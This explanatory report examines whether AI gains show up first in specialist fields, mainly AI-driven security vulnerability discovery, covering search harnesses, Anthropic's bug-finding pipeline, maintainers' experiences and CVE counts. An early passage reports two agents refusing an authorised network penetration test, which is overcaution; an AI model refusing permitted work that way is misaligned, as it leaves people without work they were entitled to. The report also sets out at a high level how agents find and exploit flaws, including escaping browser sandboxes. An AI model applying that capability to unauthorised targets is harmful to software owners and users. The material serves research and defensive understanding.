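# Why AI gains may show up first in hidden domains such as security vulnerability discovery rather than in visible consumer products

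## The claim and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Some journalists, researchers and company leaders argue that AI is now improving fastest in fields most people never see, so the public underrates what it can do. Their main example is computer security, where AI searches software for flaws that attackers could use. In their view, someone who asks a chatbot how to roast a turkey gets much the same answer as a year ago, while the best models finish programming work that would take a specialist days. They expect consumers to feel the change later.

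### The terms

A *model* is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. Developers make one by adjusting billions of internal numbers to fit a large body of text and other data. A chatbot such as ChatGPT lets people use a model through a chat window. An *agent* is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools such as a computer terminal, where it can run a program, read the result and try again. A *harness*, or scaffold, is the software that gives the model its tools, repeats its attempts and checks its results.

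Harnesses make a large difference to what an AI system can do. In *Import AI 438*, an issue of his AI research newsletter, Jack Clark (2025) described a test in which ten security professionals and several agents looked for flaws in a real university network of about 8,000 machines. Three existing agents found nothing. Two refused the task as supplied, and the third stalled in the opening stage. An agent in a harness the researchers had designed for such work performed at the level of the professionals. This report therefore uses *capability* to mean what an AI system can do when set up well, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

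A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to make the software do something it should not, such as hand over a password file. An *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw in an attack. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. Known vulnerabilities get numbers in a public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are called *CVEs*.

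In a *hidden domain*, such as security research or mathematics, mainly specialists see and judge the results. Those results can still be public, as with the CVE list, which is open to everyone but read by few. A *visible product* is something that ordinary people use and judge themselves, such as a chatbot or a driverless taxi. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through firms and households, together with the changes they make to use it well.

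### Three claims and a chain

The argument combines three claims, each of which can be true or false separately. *Unevenness* is the claim that AI gains differ greatly from task to task, *hiddenness* that the largest gains fall where ordinary users do not look, and *delay* that effects on consumer products come afterwards. Gains could be uneven without being hidden, for example if driverless taxis had improved the most. If AI transformed security research and phone owners never noticed any difference, hiddenness would be true but delay would be false.

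Unevenness has the firmest support of the three, some of it from the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well coding agents handle the company's own research work. According to EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated their success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model. This gap is wide, but it lies within one hidden domain and concerns the level of performance rather than the speed of improvement. It doesn't support hiddenness, though people often infer hiddenness from unevenness.

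For a better model to change public opinion, someone first has to put its capability to use and get sound output. That output then has to have an effect in the world, and people have to notice the effect.

A model that can find a flaw in the software of a common home router may still do the router's owners no good. Perhaps nobody with access to the model ever uses it on that router. Access can be narrow. Michigan Public (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, limited a new bug-finding model to around 50 organisations because it feared misuse. If someone does run the model, its report may be too vague for the manufacturer's engineers to confirm the flaw. Even a good report has no effect if the manufacturer never writes a patch or the owners never install it. And if every step succeeds, no owner will notice the data theft that was prevented. This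 last problem is peculiar to defensive work, because the public does not see attacks that never happen.

Large gains on individual tasks can also shrink when measured across a whole job. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reported that AI can often do in minutes mathematical work that would have taken hours, but put the overall increase in productivity at around 50%. Coming up with theorems, writing and reorganising take time too, and AI is still bad at parts of that work.

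### Where the argument comes from

The journalist Garrison Lovely made an early, clear version of this argument in January 2025, when many news stories claimed that AI had hit a wall. In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, an essay for TIME, Lovely (2025) argued that AI was still progressing, but in ways most people did not see. In June 2023 the best model barely beat chance on a set of very hard doctoral-level science questions, but by September 2024 an OpenAI model had overtaken human experts. The top score on a test of agents' ability to repair real faults in open-source software rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely pointed out that few people would notice such progress because few do graduate-level science, and most people still encountered chatbots that could not count the letters in "strawberry".

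In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely (2025) admitted that only months before he had predicted a disappointing next generation of models, and that he now thought he had been wrong about the lack of progress. Most of his evidence consisted of test scores, which measure capability. The striking exception was a paper reporting that materials scientists with AI help discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, but MIT later concluded that the paper should be withdrawn from public discussion, and TIME removed the reference. The remaining evidence included a remark by Google's chief executive that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. It showed that models had become much better, but showed very little about their effects on the world.

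Ten months later, OpenAI, the leading consumer AI company, made a similar argument about its own users. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called the gap between what most people do with AI and what AI can do "immense". OpenAI expected rapid progress to continue but daily life to "feel surprisingly constant", because the way people live has a lot of inertia. This explanation attributes the lack of visible change both to how people use AI and to how little that use changes their lives. It does not require the gains to be in specialist fields.

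Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, wrote his version of the claim in December 2025, while he was away from work with a newborn. He saw no drones or self-driving cars in his town, and his social media feeds looked much as they always had. Then, in a free moment, he asked Anthropic's coding agent to write a predator-prey simulation. It took about five minutes, whereas a similar program had taken him several weeks a decade earlier. He argued that seeing what the systems can do requires curiosity, affordable access, the ability to turn curiosity into a task, and spare time, and that most people lack at least one of these. He predicted that by the summer of 2026, people who worked with the most advanced systems would feel that they lived in a "parallel world".

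Clark's example of a toy ecosystem fits poorly with the idea that AI gains appear first in hidden domains. It is not a specialist result, and anyone who had paid for the same tool could have typed the same request. In his account, people's habits hide the gains more than the subject matter does.

Andrej Karpathy separated these strands in a post on X in April 2026, written after many people had laughed at videos of ChatGPT's voice mode fumbling simple questions. He gave three reasons for the growing gap in understanding:

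- Many people formed their opinion on free or outdated models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quoted the post, added that the voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which gave April 2024 as the limit of its knowledge. Few users would guess that the AI they can talk to is not the best one.
- Reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, works best where a computer can check the result. Code passes its tests or fails them. Nobody can grade an essay so cheaply.
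- Business customers pay more for technical work, so the companies put most of their effort there.

Outdated models affect only the use link, and the gap they cause would close as soon as free users got the newest model. Checkable rewards and commercial priorities, however, shape the capability itself. If Karpathy is right about them, a person who pays $200 a month and asks for recipes and travel advice will still miss the most dramatic part of the improvement. Of his reasons, only these two support hiddenness in the strict sense.

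The newest version of the claim adds a further obstacle. Jim VandeHei (2026), in *Post-Comprehensible AI*, a column for the news outlet Axios, wrote that AI now advances in fields so specialised that almost nobody can follow, which leaves the public dependent on a small circle of insiders. His main example is the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics until an Anthropic mathematician used Claude to prove it on 20 November 2026. Machines verified the proof's 17 million lines of code in a day, but no human yet fully understands how it works. The result was in the news within days, but the public had no means of judging it.

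Several of these people have a stake in being believed. OpenAI sells the models in question, and Clark co-founded a rival that also sells models. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and later director of AI at Tesla. When he wrote his post he was best known as a public educator, but he joined Anthropic about six weeks later, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Lovely was a freelance journalist who did not work at an AI laboratory. A company gains when customers and investors believe that its products are stronger than they look, so the claim that progress is real but hidden is convenient for it. Still, Karpathy had not been consistently enthusiastic. In October 2025 Fortune (2025) reported his view that agents were promising but far from reliable. He says the agents improved a good deal over the next six months, though his standards may have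 changed instead.

### Rival readings

A sceptic can reply that there is little gain to hide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) criticises the best-known measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes at a given success rate. Naam compared horizons that forecasters extrapolate from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He attributes the gap to test designers preferring tasks that a machine can mark as right or wrong, when real work is messier.

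This is a serious objection to the size of the gains but a weaker one to their existence. Naam himself calls the real-world abilities impressive, and OpenAI's internal figures, which he prefers to the charts, also rise quickly. According to EconoTimes, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

Another possibility is that the gains are real but narrow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest tests, which include tasks that require judgment. The models did poorly on some of these, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they graded philosophical arguments less well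 than people did. If the gains are narrow, progress is uneven and may be hidden from consumers, but it is doubtful that the gains are merely delayed in reaching them, because skill at checkable problems may never turn into the tact and common sense that consumers want. Ordinary users who see little improvement would then be right about the part of AI that concerns them. Nobody has settled how far the skill carries over, and the podcaster Robert Wiblin counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting human-level AI.

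Karpathy himself best stated the view most at odds with the claim, that consumers saw the important gains first, in his April 2025 essay *Power to the people*. He wrote that electricity, computers and the internet reached governments and large companies before households, and that language models reversed the order. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users, while organisations struggled with old systems, legal risk and their own bureaucracy. A tool that is fairly good at everything helps an amateur at most things more than it helps a company that already employs lawyers and engineers. But Karpathy expected this to change once money could buy a better ChatGPT, which it could not yet do. His later remarks about $200 subscriptions suggest that he thought this had happened, so they are more consistent with the essay than they first appear.

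Mathematics also offers some support for this reading. dynomight remarked that a normal person may feel AI has been good at mathematics for a long time. But dynomight considered language models toys for research mathematics in 2024, and was astonished by them only in early 2026. For a while, lay people thought more highly of AI's mathematical ability than specialists did, the reverse of what the claim predicts.

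### What would count against the claim

The claim that progress is uneven would be false if tasks that need judgment improved as fast as tasks that a machine can check. The claim that the gains are hidden is harder to test, because there is no agreed unit for comparing a better vulnerability report with better travel advice. Two findings would still count against it. In a blind comparison of last year's products with this year's, ordinary users might find as much improvement as specialists report. Or the specialists' gains might disappear outside the tests, with software makers rejecting most of the flaws that AI reports to them. The claim that consumer effects come later would be false if visible products changed first or if the effects never arrived. Testing that claim requires a date. Clark predicted how people who work with advanced AI would feel by the summer of 2026, but he set no date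 for effects on consumer products.

The claim is hard to disprove, because its defenders can answer any lack of visible progress by saying that the progress is hidden, and outsiders cannot always check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but it does not help readers judge the speedup. Security is a fairer test, because many of its findings end in a numbered CVE and a patch that outsiders can inspect.

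## How AI systems find security flaws

Before AI, researchers found most vulnerabilities either by reading code or by *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program huge amounts of random input and watching for crashes. AI systems use elements of both methods.

Reading code to find flaws is slow because they are rarely in the parts that look sensitive, such as the code that stores passwords. Experts start wherever the program accepts outside data and follow that data inward until they find a routine that makes an assumption the data can violate. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay that Thomas and Erin Ptacek posted in March 2026, describes the specialised knowledge this work required. Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited flaws for a living for 15 years, recalls that top exploit developers discussed the details of how computers draw fonts. Font code is dull, but it is complicated and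 handles data that an attacker can supply, so a specialist who knew it well could take over a browser. Few people cared to learn such details, and those who did went after browsers and other prized targets and rarely looked at printers.

Fuzzing needs less expertise and can run all night, but it mostly reaches states that random input is likely to produce. FFmpeg, a library that handles video for nearly every major online service, is one of the most heavily tested programs in the world, yet fuzzers and human reviewers missed a flaw in it for 16 years. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic limited to around 50 organisations, found the flaw, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain why it went unnoticed in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and uses one very high number to mean "no slice here".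 Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no real slice gets that number. In a frame with tens of thousands of slices, one does, and the program then writes to memory it shouldn't. Someone can spot this conflict by reading the code that numbers the slices alongside the code that marks their absence, but a fuzzer would find it only if it happened to generate a video with that many slices in a frame.

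### An AI search from start to finish

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told Ptacek how he searched for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. Carlini downloads a project's source code, then runs a short script that starts the agent once for every file, with the same brief request but a different file as the starting point. Each run produces a report, and the script passes it to a fresh run of the model, which tries to confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. Ptacek put the success rate of the process at almost 100% and estimated that anyone could write the scripts in 15 minutes.

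The repetition matters because a language model's output is partly random, so two runs over the same code can follow different lines of investigation. Starting the runs from different files makes them differ more and spreads the search over the whole program.

Ptacek had expected such a search to need many specialised tools, and was struck that Carlini seemed to do without them. But according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic's team did give the model debuggers and fuzzers, though no special instructions on how to use them.

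By April, Anthropic had a more organised version of the process, which Carlini and colleagues describe:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, a sealed environment with no internet access.
2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1. One that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5.
3. Separate agents start from separate files, the most promising first. Each reads code, guesses what might go wrong and runs the program to test the guess.
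4. An agent either gives up or writes a report, with an input that triggers the flaw.
5. For memory errors, an automatic detector called AddressSanitizer watches the running program and raises an alarm when it reads or writes memory it should not.
6. A final agent reads the report and discards flaws that are real but would affect almost nobody.
7. Human reviewers check the most serious reports before the software's maintainers, the people who look after it, receive them.

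The memory-error detector is a major safeguard against invented flaws. A language model can convincingly describe a flaw that does not exist, but a description alone can't set off the detector. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on Firefox and sent Mozilla 112 bugs, all of which were real.

That record is for memory errors, which the researchers say they concentrated on partly because they are the easiest flaws to check. Carlini's simpler loop also found a serious flaw in Ghost, a system for publishing websites, that let outsiders insert their own commands into its database queries. A memory-error detector cannot detect that kind of flaw, so someone has to devise another test.

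Outsiders also had questions about the first batch of results, which Anthropic announced in February as more than 500 serious flaws. *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a message from Joe Malcolm, who observed that the three flaws Anthropic had described seemed to lack CVE numbers and that two were not in any released version of the software. A flaw in unreleased code can be real without affecting the software people have installed. Malcolm also wondered whether the maintainers disagreed about the flaws' significance.

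Searching for security flaws with AI is cheap compared with expert labour, but not as cheap as the best anecdotes suggest. Anthropic spent under $20,000 on about a thousand runs searching OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs turned up a 27-year-old flaw that could let an attacker crash machines remotely, plus several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

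### Two maintainers and one scanner

In October 2026 Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that enrolled projects get their reports straight from the model, without the human review that Anthropic otherwise applies. The service is therefore a good test of what the automatic part of the process can do alone.

radare2, a toolkit for examining programs whose source code is unavailable, was one of the projects that enrolled in OSS Scanner. In *Myths in R2Land*, its pseudonymous maintainer, pancake (2026), describes maintaining more than a million lines of code alone, as a hobby. pancake had fuzzed the code for years and had already fixed the bugs that an OpenAI security tool found earlier in 2026. Two weeks after applying, pancake received 372 reports in a single email, with crash logs and inputs that reproduced the faults. pancake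 could test every report and spotted no false positives.

Anthropic's proposed fixes were less impressive. Many addressed the symptom but not the cause, or overlooked an important design decision. Some left similar bugs in nearby code. In four days, pancake fixed about 200 of the reported flaws, using three AI coding agents and a lot of manual checking. A search for similar flaws then expanded the list to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign.

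curl got a different result from the same service. This data-transfer tool runs in phones, cars, televisions and printers, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has spent almost thirty years on it. In November OSS Scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported that the maintainers accepted five. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The last was exactly backwards: its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

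Of the 45 reports, 41 led to something worth fixing, but the maintainers classified only 11% as vulnerabilities. They had recently raised their threshold for the lowest severity level, which accounts for some of the rejections.

The two results are closer than they look because pancake and Stenberg's team applied different tests. pancake checked whether the reported fault happened when he ran the supplied input. Stenberg's team also asked whether the fault would endanger anyone, which depends on how people use the software and can't be determined from a crash log alone. Anthropic has some evidence that its models judge severity well. Carlini and colleagues found that expert contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. But Anthropic paid those contractors, and they did not have to maintain the code. Stenberg thinks AI tends to find problems that no user has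 ever run into.

### Why the task suits language models

Ptacek argues that finding vulnerabilities is close to an ideal problem for an AI agent. Most new vulnerabilities are old types of mistake in new places, and a model's training data includes both the published literature on those types and an enormous amount of source code. The model can therefore describe roughly how the parts of a well-known program fit together before it is given any of the code.

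Finding security flaws is largely search. A researcher looks for a familiar pattern, then works out whether an attacker's data can reach it. Ptacek estimates that computer science takes up only a fifth of a researcher's working time, and compares the rest to solving huge jigsaw puzzles. An AI agent doesn't get bored with this work, and it can tell whether it has succeeded because an exploit either works or fails.

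His remaining reason is that expert attention has been scarce. Plenty of software has stayed safe because nobody skilled enough had bothered to attack it. Criminals who could break into a browser, for example, had little reason to study the equipment in a regional hospital. Once expert attention is abundant, attackers can target any software, including that equipment.

Stenberg's experience supports the point about background knowledge. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) lists things that AI tools can do and his older analysers could not. The AI tools can detect when code doesn't match the comment beside it, examine code for computers that the project cannot test on, and use information about how other people's libraries behave. They found bugs in code that people and conventional analysers had already checked many times.

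Ptacek put his forecast to other veteran researchers, and none disagreed with its direction, but a friend at a large software company doubted the change would come so easily. Modern systems have layers of defence, such as a *sandbox*, which confines a program so that an attacker who takes it over cannot reach the rest of the machine, so a flaw that is easy to find may still be hard to exploit. The friend also expected the best results to come from people who combine agents with serious analysis tools.

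The first of those doubts, the friend's expectation that exploitation would hold agents back, was soon outdated. Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about a week after the essay appeared, did so 181 times. In another case it got through two layers of browser sandboxing. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security tests and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend. Most of those tests measure exploitation, so the jump is clearest in that skill.

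Another colleague, whom Ptacek calls the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows, expected agents to find flaws in everything, but only as variations on well-documented themes. Much of the craft has never been written down, so a model cannot have learned it by reading. Mozilla's experience with Mythos Preview fits that prediction. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla judged the model to be as good as elite human researchers but did not see it discover any new class of vulnerability. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field, but it offers little reassurance to the rest, because the findings with the most impact in his own career tended to be the boring ones.

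### From false reports to real ones

AI had found real flaws before 2026. In late 2024 Google announced that its Big Sleep agent had discovered a previously unknown memory error in SQLite, a database engine that runs in most phones and browsers. The US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. According to *Can you just vibe vulnerabilities?*, the Challenge's 42 teams had set out to build systems that found and repaired vulnerabilities with no human help. The post treats the Challenge as serious work but is sceptical of much of the academic research, partly because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. Searching for unknown flaws avoids that problem because the answers have not been published.

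Most maintainers saw none of this, only junk reports. Stenberg told NPR that curl received 185 security reports in 2025 and that fewer than 5% described real security problems. He was convinced that AI had written the bogus ones, which could take 400 lines to say what a person would say in 50. On 1 February 2026, the project stopped paying rewards for reports.

This changed within weeks, and by April junk reports were no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them showed signs of AI use. Of these reports, 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before AI reports became common. Many of the others identified ordinary bugs.

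Better models are a more likely main cause of the improvement in reports than curl's decision to end rewards. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were only after money, which would have raised the average quality even without better models, but it would be odd for that to double the number of reports. Maintainers of Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and more than twenty other projects also told Stenberg, in a poll he called unscientific, that they were seeing the same trend, which curl's payment policy cannot explain. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, dates the improvement to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

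Stenberg has had similar results using AI himself. In March he ran one scanning tool at its maximum setting and got almost a hundred issues, none of them terrible. He judged perhaps 80 to 90% of them accurate, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*. By November the curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Most curl vulnerabilities in recent years have been minor, but in October the project moved a release forward to fix a severe one. In *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, Stenberg (2026) counted it as one of only three that severe since 2021.

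Test scores also rose. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) credits the improvement in reports to better models, and says that models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. According to Epoch AI, CyberGym gives the model a description of a known vulnerability and asks for an input that makes the program crash. This is a useful skill, but it is much easier than finding a flaw that nobody has described.

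### Whether the harness matters more than the model

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an argument broke out over how much the model matters compared with the system around it. AISLE, a company that sells AI vulnerability-finding, gave eight small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest model cost 11 cents per million tokens, or word fragments. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Stanislav Fort concluded that a company's advantage lies more in its system, meaning the harness and the expertise behind it, than in the model.

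AISLE helped the models a great deal by showing them only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and telling them that one of its values came from the network. The flaw was also fairly simple, since the program just copied more data into a space than the space could hold. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder to see. It appears only when a number is below one limit and above another at the same time, which seems impossible but can happen because a computer's fixed-size numbers wrap round when they get too big. Only one of the eight models gave a full explanation of the flaw, and another described the code as robust.

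After publication, a reader named Chase Brower pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after programmers had repaired it. Fort called this a fair test and ran it on six models, three times each. They flagged the faulty version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12. Most of these models would have been useless on a whole codebase without something else to check their answers. Fort agrees and sees this as an argument for a good harness. He also says that his experiments do not show small models finding the flaw unaided.

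Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much the narrowing had helped. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) compared five models, including Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on the same two flaws. For each flaw, each model made eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the faulty function. With the whole file, no model fully and correctly explained either flaw in any attempt. The main finding was partly correct in one of 40 attempts on OpenBSD and two of 40 on FreeBSD. With only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, but the OpenBSD flaw remained difficult.

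Even giving a model the whole file is a large hint, because someone has already picked that file out of thousands. Recognising a flaw in a few dozen lines is therefore poor evidence that a model could find it in a whole codebase. Semgrep's result is also limited, because eight attempts is a small sample compared with Anthropic's roughly one thousand runs over OpenBSD, though those were spread over many files. Semgrep also used a simple request, so its test shows what those models do without an elaborate harness, which AISLE says matters.

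AISLE then tried a fuller search. According to clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, Fort used AISLE's published harness and a small OpenAI model to find the FreeBSD flaw again for under $100. clearbluejar repeated the search over about 50 files with two models that anyone can download, and both at first appeared to miss it. A commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that AISLE had recovered only the easier flaw. The objection is fair, and the harder OpenBSD flaw is the better test of the model.

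AISLE's strongest evidence is its record of finding flaws that nobody had pointed out to it. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort claims more than 200 CVEs found with widely available models or models derived from open ones. He also cites an April release of OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, which credited AISLE with finding five vulnerabilities and Anthropic with finding one. A first scan of curl with Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities, of which the maintainers confirmed one. Stenberg called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing", but said that AI tools in general were far better than the old ones. Earlier AI scanners had already prompted between 200 and 300 bug fixes, so Mythos Preview was searching code that other AI tools had already checked. Even so, the next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, including six that AISLE had found,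 as Paganini (2026) reported in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*.

Measuring what the model contributes requires keeping the harness the same and changing only the model. Anthropic did roughly this with about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects, giving each model one run at each. Mythos Preview caused more than twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 or the smaller Sonnet 4.6. It also took complete control of ten programs, which neither of the other models did even once. Because Anthropic graded the crashes by severity, the test doesn't separate finding flaws from exploiting them, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to luck.

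Each party in this dispute has concluded that the part it sells matters most, but their results are compatible. A good harness lets ordinary models find many real flaws, and a stronger model in the same harness finds more, especially when it has to prove that a flaw can be exploited. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws for a given budget, because the model's release coincided with a surge in spending on searches. It thought the clearer gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

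If AISLE's record is sound, publicly available models were finding serious vulnerabilities from mid-2025, many months before Mythos Preview made headlines. Little of that capability was secret, but few people had built a harness that could bring it out, and most maintainers knew AI mainly through the junk bug reports they received.

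## What the counts of discovered flaws show

If AI is as good at finding flaws as those results suggest, the CVE list should have grown unusually fast in 2026, and it did. Google's Threat Intelligence Group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to *Google*, Greig's (2026) report for the news site The Record. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year by 13 November. CVE.ICU, a site that tracks the list, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

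The growth sped up in the autumn. Zero Day Clock, another tracking site, listed 57,883 CVEs for the first eight months of the year. Subtracting that from CVE.ICU's total leaves roughly 40,000 for the next two and a half months, or about 16,000 a month. The two sites may count somewhat differently, but not differently enough to explain the increase from 10,740 in August.

A CVE count depends on reporting practices as well as on the number of flaws found. More than 400 organisations, many of them software makers, can issue CVE numbers, and they differ in which flaws get one and when they publish. The busiest day of the first four months was 25 March, with 619 new entries, because a company that tracks flaws in WordPress add-ons, the Linux kernel team and Apple all published batches that day, according to Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*. Entries are also dated by publication,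 which can come long after someone found the flaw.

### Microsoft, Firefox and Linux

Microsoft releases most of its patches on one day each month. Before June 2026, a release covered about 100 vulnerabilities on average. September's covered 975 and October's 1,415, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), a post for Cisco's threat-research group, Talos. Talos attributes the surge to AI models working through decades of old code. Some of that work may have happened inside Microsoft. *Patch Tuesday May 2026* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, noted that a Microsoft team called WARP had found several critical flaws. The team had first appeared in the acknowledgements in April, and Rapid7 could only speculate that it knew a lot about AI-powered research.

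The link between AI and particular flaws is clearer for Firefox, because Mozilla and Anthropic worked together and published the results. According to Aggarwal and Singh's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Opus 4.6 scanned about 6,000 files in two weeks and reported 112 bugs. Mozilla confirmed 22 of these as vulnerabilities that deserved CVEs, including 14 of high severity. A stronger model then found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single April release, Firefox 150. Mozilla published only 176 CVEs in the first four months of the year, so many of those fixes must have shared a CVE number or gone without one, which means the CVE count understates what AI found in Firefox.

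For the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, the list has the opposite problem because it includes harmless bugs. The kernel team began issuing its own numbers in February 2024, then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions, as Epoch AI (2026) explains. The team knows that some of these bugs are harmless but numbers them anyway because "any bug could be a security bug", a policy that made it the third-largest issuer in 2025, according to Jericho (2026), in *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean*. Its count for the first four months of the year rose from 804 in 2025 to 1,022 in 2026, an increase of 27%, against 141% for Mozilla. The kernel's biggest jump came in 2024, because of a change of policy.

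### Why the forecasts missed

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of people who handle security breaches, forecasts the number of CVEs each year. In February, its median forecast for 2026 was 59,427, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026).

FIRST's model extrapolated from past publication counts, accounting for a lasting change in publication patterns in 2017 and 2018. Its range extended further above its central estimate than below it because a rise was more likely than a fall. Éireann Leverett, who leads the forecasting team, told Computer Weekly (2026) that emerging technologies had come up in discussion, but that most of the result was "just statistics". Such a method can widen its range to allow for surprises, but it can't predict a new way of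 finding flaws. SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026) reported a median of 51,018 for 2027, so the model's central estimate was that the total would fall after 2026.

In June FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reported that disclosures were running 46.3% above the earlier projection. This percentage overstates the error in February's forecast. Jerry Gamblin, a co-author of the forecast, had compared the 20,293 CVEs published by the end of April with a path that reached only 43,757 by December. If that path is scaled up to end at the published median of 59,427, it gives about 18,800 CVEs by the end of April, and the actual count is only about 8% higher.

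The new model greatly underestimated the count for August. It smoothed the daily counts from January 2020 to April 2026 and carried the recent pattern forward, which gave about 5,500 CVEs for the month. Google counted nearly twice as many. The model's data ended three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and a month before Microsoft's releases began to grow. Gamblin had warned that the forecast depended on publishers continuing as they were. He also expected AI to matter much more in the second half of the year, but a model fitted to past counts could not reflect that.

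The total passed 66,000 in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). At the end of that month, Greig reported a newer projection of 96,000 for the whole year, which the total passed in mid-November. February's wide range has been more accurate than any of the point forecasts, but if the autumn pace continued through December, the year would finish at about 123,000, slightly above the top of that range.

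### How much of the rise is due to AI

Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". But in its latest review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of 93,450 CVEs (about 0.5%) to Anthropic.

Both statements can be true. The 442 are a minimum for one company and exclude whatever AISLE and everyone else found. They may also exclude much of the work of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos Preview with selected organisations. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's public record does not cover flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Bressers's "majority" is an expert's impression, not a tally, and his company sells vulnerability data.

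Timing helps to separate AI from the other causes. In the first four months of the year, most of the growth came from cataloguing. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, went from 785 CVEs in the same months of 2025 to 4,313, partly because its staff were assigning CVE numbers to old security notices that had none. VulnCheck went from 26 to 837 by numbering flaws that no other body had claimed. Gamblin attributes almost all of the 6,420 CVEs above his projection to these two organizations. That slightly overstates their role, since their combined increase of about 4,300 is roughly two-thirds of the excess. At that time he put the share of AI-discovered flaws below 1%, though he too could count only those that somebody had credited to AI.

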